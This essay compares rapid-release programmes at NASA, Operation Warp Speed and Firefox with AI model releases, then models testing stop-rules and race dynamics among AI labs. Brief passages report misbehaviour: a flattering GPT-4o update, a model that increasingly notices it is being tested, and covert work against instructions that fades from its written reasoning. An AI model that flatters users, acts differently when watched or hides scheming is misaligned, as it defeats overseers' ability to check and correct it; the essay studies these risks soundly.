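According to Nextgov (2000), NASA's traditional planetary missions flew about twice a decade and cost $1 billion or more each. In the 1990s NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, replaced them with many small missions under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". The historian Howard McCurdy counted 16 of them between 1992 and 1999, including five to Mars. One of these, Pathfinder, landed a small rover there in 1997 and was a great success.

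Ten of the 16 missions succeeded, and most of the failures came at the end. According to the article *"Faster, better, cheaper" approach*, four of the six missions that NASA launched in 1998 and 1999 failed. An infrared telescope failed shortly after its launch in March 1999. NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter that September, and the $165 million Mars Polar Lander and two small probes that travelled with it in December.

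The orbiter's failure began with a mix-up over units. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin gave the force of the thrusters in pounds, but NASA's navigators took the figures to be in newtons, which are about four and a half times smaller. The spacecraft came in too close to the planet. *Beyond Fast Cheap and Broke* (Moomaw, 1999) reported the review board's view that the error would not have caused a disaster if the mission's directors had taken their opportunities to catch it. The navigators had noticed that the spacecraft was drifting from its predicted course, but the team didn't use the final correction available to them.

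Investigators never established for certain why the lander was lost, because NASA had saved money by building it without a radio link for the descent. They thought the jolt of unfolding its legs had probably made the software register a landing and switch off the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. A test of the legs should have found this fault, but engineers had wired the sensors wrongly. After correcting the wiring, they did not repeat the part of the test in which the legs unfolded. An AI developer takes the same kind of risk if it fixes a safeguard and launches without retesting it.

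NASA asked A. Thomas Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive, to lead a panel on the losses. He said the slogan was still worthy but that too much emphasis on "cheaper" had put the Mars programme in jeopardy, according to Science News' *Reviewers see red over recent Mars programs*. His panel judged that the two 1998 Mars projects were underfunded by at least 30%. Independent reviewers found that NASA had no guidelines for applying the slogan, which left project managers with "different interpretations of what is prudent risk", according to Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000). The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, We Have a Problem* reported 80-hour weeks, cut corners and curtailed testing at NASA, whose budget had fallen by 5% in real terms since 1993.

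The launch dates for these projects were fixed because Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight only about once every 26 months. NASA had also capped the budget and settled the scientific goals. The managers could cut only testing, spare parts and staff, and no one could see the effects of those cuts until the spacecraft arrived. Goldin later said at a press conference that he had asked his staff to push harder after their successes and that "I pushed it too hard".

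The approach still looks reasonable on cost alone. If each mission costs $165 million and six in 16 fail, NASA pays $264 million for each success, about a quarter of the price of one traditional mission. That comparison is too favorable to the small missions, because the large ones carried more instruments and could answer more questions. But cheap, fast missions could still produce good results as long as NASA could accept losing some spacecraft and learn from each loss before building the next.

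The early successes were also poor evidence about the risk. NASA succeeded with about nine of the programme's first ten missions, but one failure in ten is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 40%, which is roughly the programme's final rate. Goldin pushed harder because of the early record, although it could not show how close he was to the limit.

### How money bought time for Covid-19 vaccines

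A vaccine can take ten years or longer to develop, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by the GAO, the US government's auditors. The FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. The companies cut years from the usual schedule, although eleven months understates the work because scientists had already spent years on the underlying technology and on related viruses.

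Vaccine development is normally slow partly because its steps happen in sequence. A company tests a vaccine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then tens of thousands, and usually waits for each result before paying for the next step. It builds a production line last because most candidates fail. In Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme, companies combined or overlapped some of these trial stages and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials ended, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The government also backed vaccines that worked in different ways, so that one scientific failure wouldn't end the whole programme.

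If a vaccine failed, its doses would be worthless, and the government had agreed to bear much of that cost. It promised Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion, for example, but the two companies had to postpone their vaccine in December 2020 after weak results in older people. Overlapping the stages added some risk, because more volunteers received a vaccine before the early results were complete. But the final trials were not cut back, and Pfizer's had more than 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo.

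The pandemic also sped up the trials. They were designed to end after a certain number of participants had caught Covid-19, and the virus was spreading fast in the autumn of 2020. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill and only eight in the vaccine group did, which gave an estimated efficacy of 95%. If infections had been rare, the trial would have needed many more months or participants to reach that result, no matter how much money the government spent.

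The FDA also put evidence ahead of a deadline. President Trump had wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020. In October the agency told companies that it expected at least half of the trial participants to have been followed for two months after their last dose, which in practice ruled out a vaccine before the election.

When the first people were vaccinated, nobody knew how long protection would last, because the typical trial participant had been followed for only about two months. The trials had not shown how well the vaccines prevented transmission, and they had left out pregnant women and most children. They were also too small to find very rare side effects. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, and a similar number in Johnson & Johnson's. Even if no one in a group of that size had a particular side effect, by the rule of three it could still affect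 as many as 1 person in 7,000.

One such side effect appeared in April 2021. US authorities had found six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million people who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and they paused its use for ten days while they investigated. They found the cases because they were collecting reports on everyone who had been vaccinated. A trial would have needed millions of participants to have a good chance of catching something that rare. Any feasible trial would therefore have left rare harms uncertain, but a slower one would have shown more about how long protection lasted. By GAO's count, the FDA authorised three vaccines for emergency use. The faster schedule took more money and left some long-term effects unknown, but it did not reduce the size of the final trials.

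### Faster releases of Firefox

Software companies have the most experience of frequent releases. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used to publish a major version about once a year, but in 2011 it switched to one every six weeks. Mozilla's *Rapidity* (2011) argued that small, frequent releases improve quality as well as speed. They might improve quality because an engineer who would wait only six weeks for the next version is less tempted to push in unfinished work than one who would wait a year.

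Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014) tested the claim in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* by comparing Firefox versions from before and after the change. In the later versions, the proportion of bugs did not rise significantly and developers fixed bugs faster, but users ran into bugs sooner after starting the program. Mozilla released faster without much loss of quality, though it would be a stretch to say that quality improved.

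After Firefox switched to rapid releases, companies that had it on many computers lacked time to check each new version, and customer support became more expensive, according to *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013). In a longer study under the same title, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues examined 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests between 2006 and 2012. After the switch, testers worked more continuously and concentrated on the riskiest features, but they ran a less varied set of tests, and Mozilla found it harder to keep a large community of volunteer testers. This deeper but narrower testing suits a browser in which each version changes little, because most of what the testers skip is the same as in the last version. It suits a newly trained AI model much less, since training can change any part of the model's behaviour.

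### Whether teams can be fast and stable

DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It asks how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure and how quickly the team recovers. Its best-known finding is that fast teams are usually also stable. In its 2019 survey, the best teams released changes 208 times as often as the weakest, and their changes were one seventh as likely to fail.

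These are survey answers from people describing their own teams, and they don't show that going faster makes a team more stable. Good engineering probably produces both speed and stability. Teams that make small changes, test them automatically and can reverse a bad one in minutes can release often with few serious failures. A team without these habits can't expect the same result from setting earlier release dates.

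AI coding tools have tested this further, because they let teams write more code without improving how they check it. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. A year later, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 respondents, described AI as an amplifier of good organisations' strengths and struggling ones' dysfunctions. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reported that AI now increased the amount of software delivered but often reduced stability. He told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

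The latest figures are weaker evidence. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, relays a 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI. It says that incidents per pull request (a proposed change to a program) rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%, while the share of changes that failed rose from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. The first two figures can't describe the same teams, because they would mean the teams were making fewer than half as many changes as before, yet the post says they were completing more work. The rise in monthly incidents is compatible with the higher failure rate, since a third more changes, failing at 6% instead of 5%, would produce 60% more failures. A team that looks only at its failure rate can easily overlook a small loss of quality, but users are affected by the total number of failures.

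### How far the comparisons hold for AI

The table lists conditions that helped these programmes go fast without an obvious loss of safety, or at least kept the damage small.

| What helped | Where | For an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Testers could count the harm itself | Vaccine trials counted cases of Covid-19 | Possible for common faults; tests for catastrophic misuse rely on substitutes such as question sets |
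| Failures showed quickly | Firefox crashed; spacecraft stopped responding | Quick for odd behaviour in a chat, slow for misuse that the user hides |
| The maker could undo the release | Mozilla could send out a new version | Possible for a model on the developer's servers, impossible for one that others have downloaded |
| Losses fell on whoever set the date | NASA lost its own robots | They often fall on others, such as Hugging Face |
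| Someone else could refuse the date | The FDA, in October 2020 | Rare, since most rules on testing are voluntary |

Software seems the closest comparison because an AI model is also software, and developers do reverse releases. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o three days after finishing the rollout, and Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone. For faults of this kind, a developer can reasonably do what Mozilla did and release often, provided that it can also detect a problem quickly. Roughly, the harm a release does before its withdrawal is

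uses per day × failure rate × days until the developer notices and withdraws it

A model that has 10 million conversations a day and fails seriously in one in a million of them will cause about 30 serious failures if the developer withdraws it after three days, and about 1,800 if nobody notices the problem for six months. Detecting failures therefore matters as much as being able to withdraw the model.

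Some releases can't be reversed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, anyone can copy them, run the model on their own computers and train away its refusals. The developer can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation, so the last term in the formula has no end. A theft of the weights would have the same effect. Even when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, switching it off doesn't recall what someone has already obtained from it, such as stolen data or working instructions for a weapon. Experience with Firefox and DORA's surveys is of little use in these cases. Releasing weights is more like vaccinating people, because doctors can't take back a dose they have given.

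The vaccine programme also depended on conditions that AI developers can't buy. The companies could measure the benefit directly because thousands of participants were exposed to the virus in ordinary life. AI testers can't wait for a certain number of biological attacks before deciding whether a model is dangerous, so they will still have to infer the risk from indirect evidence, however many of them a developer hires. A developer can still pay for work it may not need, such as safeguards against an ability that tests have not yet confirmed, much as the vaccine companies made doses before the results came in.

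A deadline can shorten more of the safety testing in AI than in medicines. By the time a company applies to the FDA, it has usually spent years on trials, and the FDA's deadline affects only the final review. An AI developer's launch date can shorten nearly all the safety testing of the final model. If the effect of deadlines on drug safety is real, this suggests a larger effect in AI. But researchers were able to study drugs because the FDA records every approval date and collects reports of side effects. Although those reports miss many cases, nothing comparable exists for AI models.

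The FDA's incentives are easier to compare with those of AI developers, who also face the consequences of a late launch sooner than the consequences of a weak test. But the FDA had no commercial interest in the drugs it approved, while an AI developer usually makes the final decision about its own product.

NASA's deadline for a Mars launch was harder to move than any AI developer's, because a team that missed its launch window had to wait more than two years for the next one. No physical constraint stops an AI developer from launching a week later to finish testing, but it would lose a week of sales and perhaps some of its lead over a rival. It has to decide whether the extra testing is worth that loss.

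## Choosing a release date when delay is costly and harm is uncertain

A developer can decide whether to test for another week by estimating, in money, the harm the tests would prevent on average and comparing it with the sales lost to the delay. These figures will be rough guesses, but writing them down lets the developer see which guess the release date depends on.

### A rule for when to stop testing

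The rule uses four numbers. The first, p, is the chance that the model has a serious flaw when testing starts. The second, q, is the share of remaining flaws that a week of testing finds, and it depends on how good the tests are. H is the harm, in money, from releasing a model with such a flaw, and C is the cost of each week of delay.

The first week prevents harm only if the flaw exists and the tests find it, so it is worth p × q × H. The second week matters only if the first week's tests missed the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − q, and so on. In general,

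value of week t = p × (1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ × q × H

The developer should keep testing while another week of testing is worth more than C. Each week is worth less than the one before, because testing has probably already found any flaw.

Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.3, H is $2 billion and C is $50 million. The first four weeks of testing are worth $120 million, $84 million, $59 million and $41 million, so the developer should stop after three, because the fourth is worth less than it costs. The table varies q and H one at a time, keeping p at 0.2 and C at $50 million.

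| Harm the developer counts | Flaws found per week | Value of first week | Value of last week worth running | Stop after | Chance of releasing a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 30% | $120 million | $59 million | 3 weeks | 6.9% |
| $10 billion | 30% | $600 million | $71 million | 7 weeks | 1.6% |
| $1 billion | 30% | $60 million | $60 million | 1 week | 14% |
| $2 billion | 10% | $40 million | None | 0 weeks | 20% |

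In the third row, a developer's model could do $10 billion of harm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of it. The rest would fall on others, such as the owners of hacked computers. The developer does best for itself by stopping testing after one week, but this leaves everyone else worse off. Six more weeks would have cost it $300 million and prevented about $1.24 billion of harm on average, most of it to other people.

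In the last row, every week of testing costs more than the harm it prevents, but without testing the developer would release a model with a one-in-five chance of doing $2 billion of harm, an average loss of $400 million. Tests that found 30% of flaws a week instead of 10% would prevent $263 million of harm in three weeks at a cost of $150 million, so it would be worth paying up to $113 million for them. Tests that found 60% a week would make the release faster and safer still, because the developer could stop after two weeks with a 3.2% chance of releasing the flaw.

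Under this rule, errors in H, the hardest number to guess, change the release date fairly little. With q at 0.3, doubling H adds about two weeks of testing, and a tenfold error in H moves the date by six or seven weeks.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The formula suits a planner who fixes the length of testing in advance. A planner who decides again after each clean week should lower p each time, because clean results make a flaw less likely. After seven clean weeks, the chance of a flaw is about 2.0%. With $10 billion at stake, the eighth week is then worth $61 million, and the developer should run it.

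The rule also assumes that the developer can fix every flaw it finds and that the fixes cost nothing. The earlier schedule allowed eight working days for fixes and retests, which would cost $80 million at $50 million a week. That is small next to $2 billion, but it would matter if the flaw were minor.

A constant q is the least realistic assumption. Testers usually find the obvious flaws first, so q falls over time, and a given test will miss some flaws however long it runs. If the tests cannot detect 40% of possible flaws, the first week is worth only $72 million and the developer should stop testing after two weeks. The chance of releasing a flaw is then 14%, twice the simple rule's estimate.

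Some tests produce no results until they finish, so planners should judge each one as a whole rather than week by week. A four-week trial that catches 60% of flaws on its last day shows no benefit in its first three weeks, but the full trial costs $200 million and prevents $240 million of harm.

### What a week of delay costs

For the developer, the cost of delay, C, consists of lost profit, the pay of staff who are waiting, and lost time ahead of rivals. Managers can easily overstate it by counting customers who subscribe a week later as lost. They can also overlook the effect of the delay on people who would have used the model.

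Users lose real benefits when a release is delayed. Bengio and colleagues describe useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education, and report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. During a delay, users miss out on the new model's improvement over the one they already have. If 20 million people would each gain $5 a week from the new model, after paying for it, a week's delay costs them $100 million, twice what it costs the developer.

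However, much of the developer's own loss may be a gain for its competitors. If they gain $40 million of the $50 million, society loses only the remaining $10 million plus the users' $100 million. With C at $110 million and H at $10 billion, the developer should stop testing after five weeks. That is two weeks earlier than the result that ignored users, and four weeks later than a developer would stop if it bore a tenth of the harm.

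Delay can also reduce safety. GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injections much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so each week of waiting left customers with the more vulnerable model. Delay also hurts security staff if the model could help them find holes in their own systems. A planner should subtract such losses from the value of testing or add them to C, but not both.

H must include a dollar value for harm to people as well as property. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) started from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head and implies $10 million per life. At that value, the $10 billion in the example equals about 1,000 deaths. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year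 to reduce catastrophic AI risk would be justified even without counting the benefit to future generations. The estimate depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The stopping rule includes the harm a week of testing prevents, but a developer may also gain by waiting for evidence from elsewhere. Economists call this gain the value of waiting, and it matters most when a decision cannot be reversed.

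Suppose a release is worth $1 billion, there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would do $10 billion of harm, and an outside laboratory will know for certain in four weeks whether it does. Releasing now is worth $1 billion minus 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million on average. Waiting costs $200 million, but the developer can then release only if the laboratory finds no flaw, so waiting is worth 95% of $1 billion, minus $200 million, or $750 million on average. Waiting is better by $250 million, even though releasing now also has a positive expected value.

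If the developer could withdraw the model before it did more than $1 billion of harm, releasing now would be worth $950 million and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting is also a mistake if no new evidence is coming, because a month without testing costs $200 million and does not change the odds.

Governments face the same problem when deciding when to regulate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A developer that waits for evidence bears much of the cost itself, whereas releases continue while a government waits, and the public carries the risk.

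Firms can gather evidence from their rivals' releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, argue that firms may hold back to do this, so that fewer enter the market than would be best for the firms together. They also find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases, which are more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Competition can therefore make releases too late or too early, although the short leads and frequent launches of 2026 look much more like premature release.

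### Why rivals race

Delay costs a developer more when it has a rival. If all developers delayed by a week, none would lose its place, and the $40 million in the example above would not change hands. A developer that delays alone loses the full amount. Several economic models start from this difference to study how much safety developers maintain under competition.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner causes a disaster, every team gets nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains.

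Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, know each other's position and care only about winning. The weaker team can score 0.5 by giving up all safety, so the stronger team can keep a safety level of only 0.2 and still win, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If each team instead values a safe win by its rival at half the value of its own, the stronger team can raise its safety to 0.4. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, leaving it less than a 20% chance of a safe win. It does better by letting the stronger team win, because a 40% chance of a safe win by its rival is worth as much to it as a 20% chance of its own.

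*Racing to the precipice* finds that adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about capabilities can also increase it, since a team that knows how far behind it is also knows how much safety it must give up to catch up. In the paper's very simple model, each team chooses once, more safety always means less speed, and no team can see a rival's choice and respond.

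*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, each shifts towards speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to end up worse off.

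An invented example shows how a firm can rationally join a race in which it expects to lose money. Five firms compete for a prize of $100 billion, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm $200 billion, whether or not it took part. A racing firm has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so it expects 0.7 × $20 billion − 0.3 × $200 billion, a loss of $46 billion. If it drops out, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 28%, and it expects to lose $56 billion. Racing therefore reduces its expected loss by $10 billion, even though no firm would lose anything if all five stopped.

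This gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, points out, because rules that bind everyone relieve each firm of the pressure to keep pace. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, they spend some of the extra resources on safety, so limits on computing power might make AGI less safe.

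### How much faster three labs go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race between AI labs. He models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing to making models more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Danger accumulates each month a powerful model exists and each time a lab trains a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

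A lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by more than a certain hurdle. (For small risks, the hazard is almost the same as the probability of catastrophe.) For a racing lab,

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values money received a month later), π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.75% is three times the discount rate, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5% comes from the contest. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, the contest would not change and all the danger would be counted, so the hurdle would be r, or 0.25% a month.

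| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. If every lab spent 25% of its computing on safety, the labs would offset part of the benefit by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

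These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the racing labs would spend the 50% he had assumed. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is about seven times the common one instead of 33 times. The labs' objective also omits what customers gain from better models, so under the common rule only the discount rate counts against delay. This omission partly explains the 69-month period with almost no capability research.

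Gan also addresses the best argument against slowing down. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, a society that completes them in five years is exposed to danger for less time than one that takes twenty, and that richer societies can afford more safety. In Gan's model, the first point is correct if safety knowledge doesn't grow during the delay. Each extra month then only adds exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. Delay helps when people learn enough during it to outweigh the longer exposure, so a developer that asks for more time should be able to say how it will use that time.

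### When rivals hold each other back

Competition does not always lead developers to race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether firms interested only in profit would ever slow down without a government to make them.

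In one model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g. Development is safe while the leading firm's AI stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits may happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

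The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, as a rate per unit of time, compares with two cutoffs.

| Danger of racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and joint restraint can last |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint can last, and constant racing cannot |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get by racing instead of both keeping pace with safety. If the danger is below it, both gain by racing. The upper cutoff is roughly what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the danger is above it, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because the leading model determines the danger to both firms.

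In intermediate cases, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced. That loss is enough to keep the race going, but it is so small that a little trust between the firms would be enough to stop it.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half of full speed, but 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine tenths. A much smaller danger can then keep the firms in step. This is another reason to spend money on better safety research and tests as well as on more time.

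Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can develop at full speed for L months before its rival sees the result, it can build a hidden lead of L × (1 − g) months of full-speed progress, where g is the speed of safe development as a fraction of full speed. With safe development at half speed and a six-month lag, the lead is three months. Unless the danger is very high, restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator inside each company could shorten the lag.

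This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but firms use information differently in the two models. Teams that choose their safety level once can use it only to work out how much safety they must cut. Firms that compete repeatedly can use it to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, and speed up if it isn't. AI developers are more like the firms that compete repeatedly, because they release models every few weeks and watch each other closely, though they see little of each other's unreleased work.

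Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate where the real industry falls. Their model has only two firms, and the firms' spending doesn't affect how fast safety improves. With five or more developers in several countries, each would have to watch many rivals.

### An experiment with paired players

Very few experiments have tested whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

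Players who won or tied faced a risk of a setback proportional to their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time would have a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, but the data did not support them. Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as players in the 60% group. A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

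They then explored the data for other patterns, using 2,888 choices by 338 people from the second round onward. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

Falling behind may encourage risk, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for copying. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the model left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

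Copying can spread caution as well as risk-taking, since a Safe choice invites a Safe reply. This fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms either all race or all hold back. Fernández Domingos and Han found similar behaviour in a simulation where higher-earning strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start Safe and then copy the opponent.

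The experiment cannot show that competition made people unsafe, because it had no comparison group without rivals. It also left out the most important feature of the race models, a disaster that hurts everyone. The setback fell only on the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from a flawed AI model would fall on others. The players were also individuals who knew the exact odds, while a company has to guess p and H and has a board, lawyers, customers and safety staff who may object. The results are a reason to study how developers react to each other's launches, but they don't predict how many weeks of testing a company will cut.

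### Making safety pay

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a bigger possible disaster isn't enough to make companies careful if everyone shares the loss. Let D be each developer's loss from the catastrophe and p the probability that it happens. A developer that deploys first expects the leader's prize minus pD. One that waits expects the follower's prize minus pD, because its rival deploys anyway. The difference is the leader's prize minus the follower's. D cancels out, so however large it is, it gives neither developer a reason to wait.

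Fudenberg and Koh found that enough danger does produce restraint. Their disagreement with Tan is over whether waiting changes p, the probability of harm. In Tan's race, the rival deploys with the same risk whatever the other developer does. But if one developer's restraint lowers the probability from p₁ to p₂, because the leading model is now less dangerous or because the rival slows too, waiting reduces expected harm by (p₁ − p₂)D, and a large enough D will outweigh the prize. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to be careful if it is well ahead of everyone, but very little reason if three rivals are a week behind it.

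Tan proposes changing developers' payoffs directly. Private liability would make the developer that causes a disaster pay for it. In his two-player model, the reckless race ends when that liability reaches 2D, the full cost to both developers. Developers could also agree to share the winner's prize so that coming second is less of a loss, for instance through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extreme profits.

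Under the stopping rule, greater liability could make a developer test for much longer. The developer that bore a tenth of $10 billion in harm stopped testing after one week, but it would test for six if courts or insurers made it bear half. A company can't pay more than it owns, though, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect damages after an extinction-level event, but argues that liability would still deter unsafe releases because a developer can't know in advance whether a failure will be small enough to end up in court.

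Customers and governments can also punish a careless release, but perhaps not severely enough. A 19-day suspension like that of Claude Fable 5 would cost a developer about $136 million at $50 million a week. If that were the whole penalty for a flaw, and p were 0.2 and q were 0.3, the first week of testing would be worth only $8 million to the developer. Reputational damage would have to be several times larger than the lost sales before testing paid for itself. Customers can cause such a loss only if they can tell which models are safer, and late or vague system cards make that harder.

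Audits alone do not remove the incentive to hurry. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits with no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that it would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would gain as much as before from arriving early. His labs slow to the coordinated pace only under a common rule or if they all publish their capability findings immediately, so that none can gain a lead. In practice labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released.

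## Shortening the schedule and what each method gives up

A developer that won't move its launch date can still change how it fits testing in before launch. The worked schedule, which takes 34 working days from the final checkpoint and costs a little over $1 million, is the baseline for what each change saves. Most changes cost money, and nearly all weaken some part of the evidence.

### Testing earlier checkpoints

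Testers can start before final training ends if the developer gives them an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a usable one exists 15 working days before the final version. Engineers spend those days on elicitation and safeguards, while external evaluators spend the first 15 days of their 20-day window testing the earlier checkpoint. The evaluators spend their last five days on the final checkpoint. Meanwhile, the developer repeats the question sets and agent tasks on it. The agent tasks finish last, on day 10. Fixes, retests, paperwork and review take another 12 days, so the decision comes on day 22 instead of day 34. Repeating the tests costs about $350,000 in staff time and computing.

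OpenAI already does some of this. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the practice back to GPT-4.

If an early checkpoint can already help someone break into a network, the final version almost certainly can too, because more training seldom removes an ability. The developer can therefore start on safeguards at once. If the checkpoint scores low, the developer learns much less, since the remaining training may raise the score.

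Early checkpoints can also reveal behavior that isn't visible in the final one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that during one stage of o3's training, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. It also reports that a model's tendency to work covertly against its instructions can grow during training and then disappear from its written reasoning. A tester who saw only the released version would find no trace of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related point about the Hugging Face attack, which arose long before any final checkpoint existed. Early testing is therefore worth doing even when it saves no time, as long as the developer doesn't let early results replace the final ones.

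### Running tests in parallel

The worked schedule already overlaps most of its tasks. The main gain left is the week saved by fixing and retesting faults during the external window. To save that week, the developer pays for capacity it may not need, as the Covid-19 vaccine programme did.

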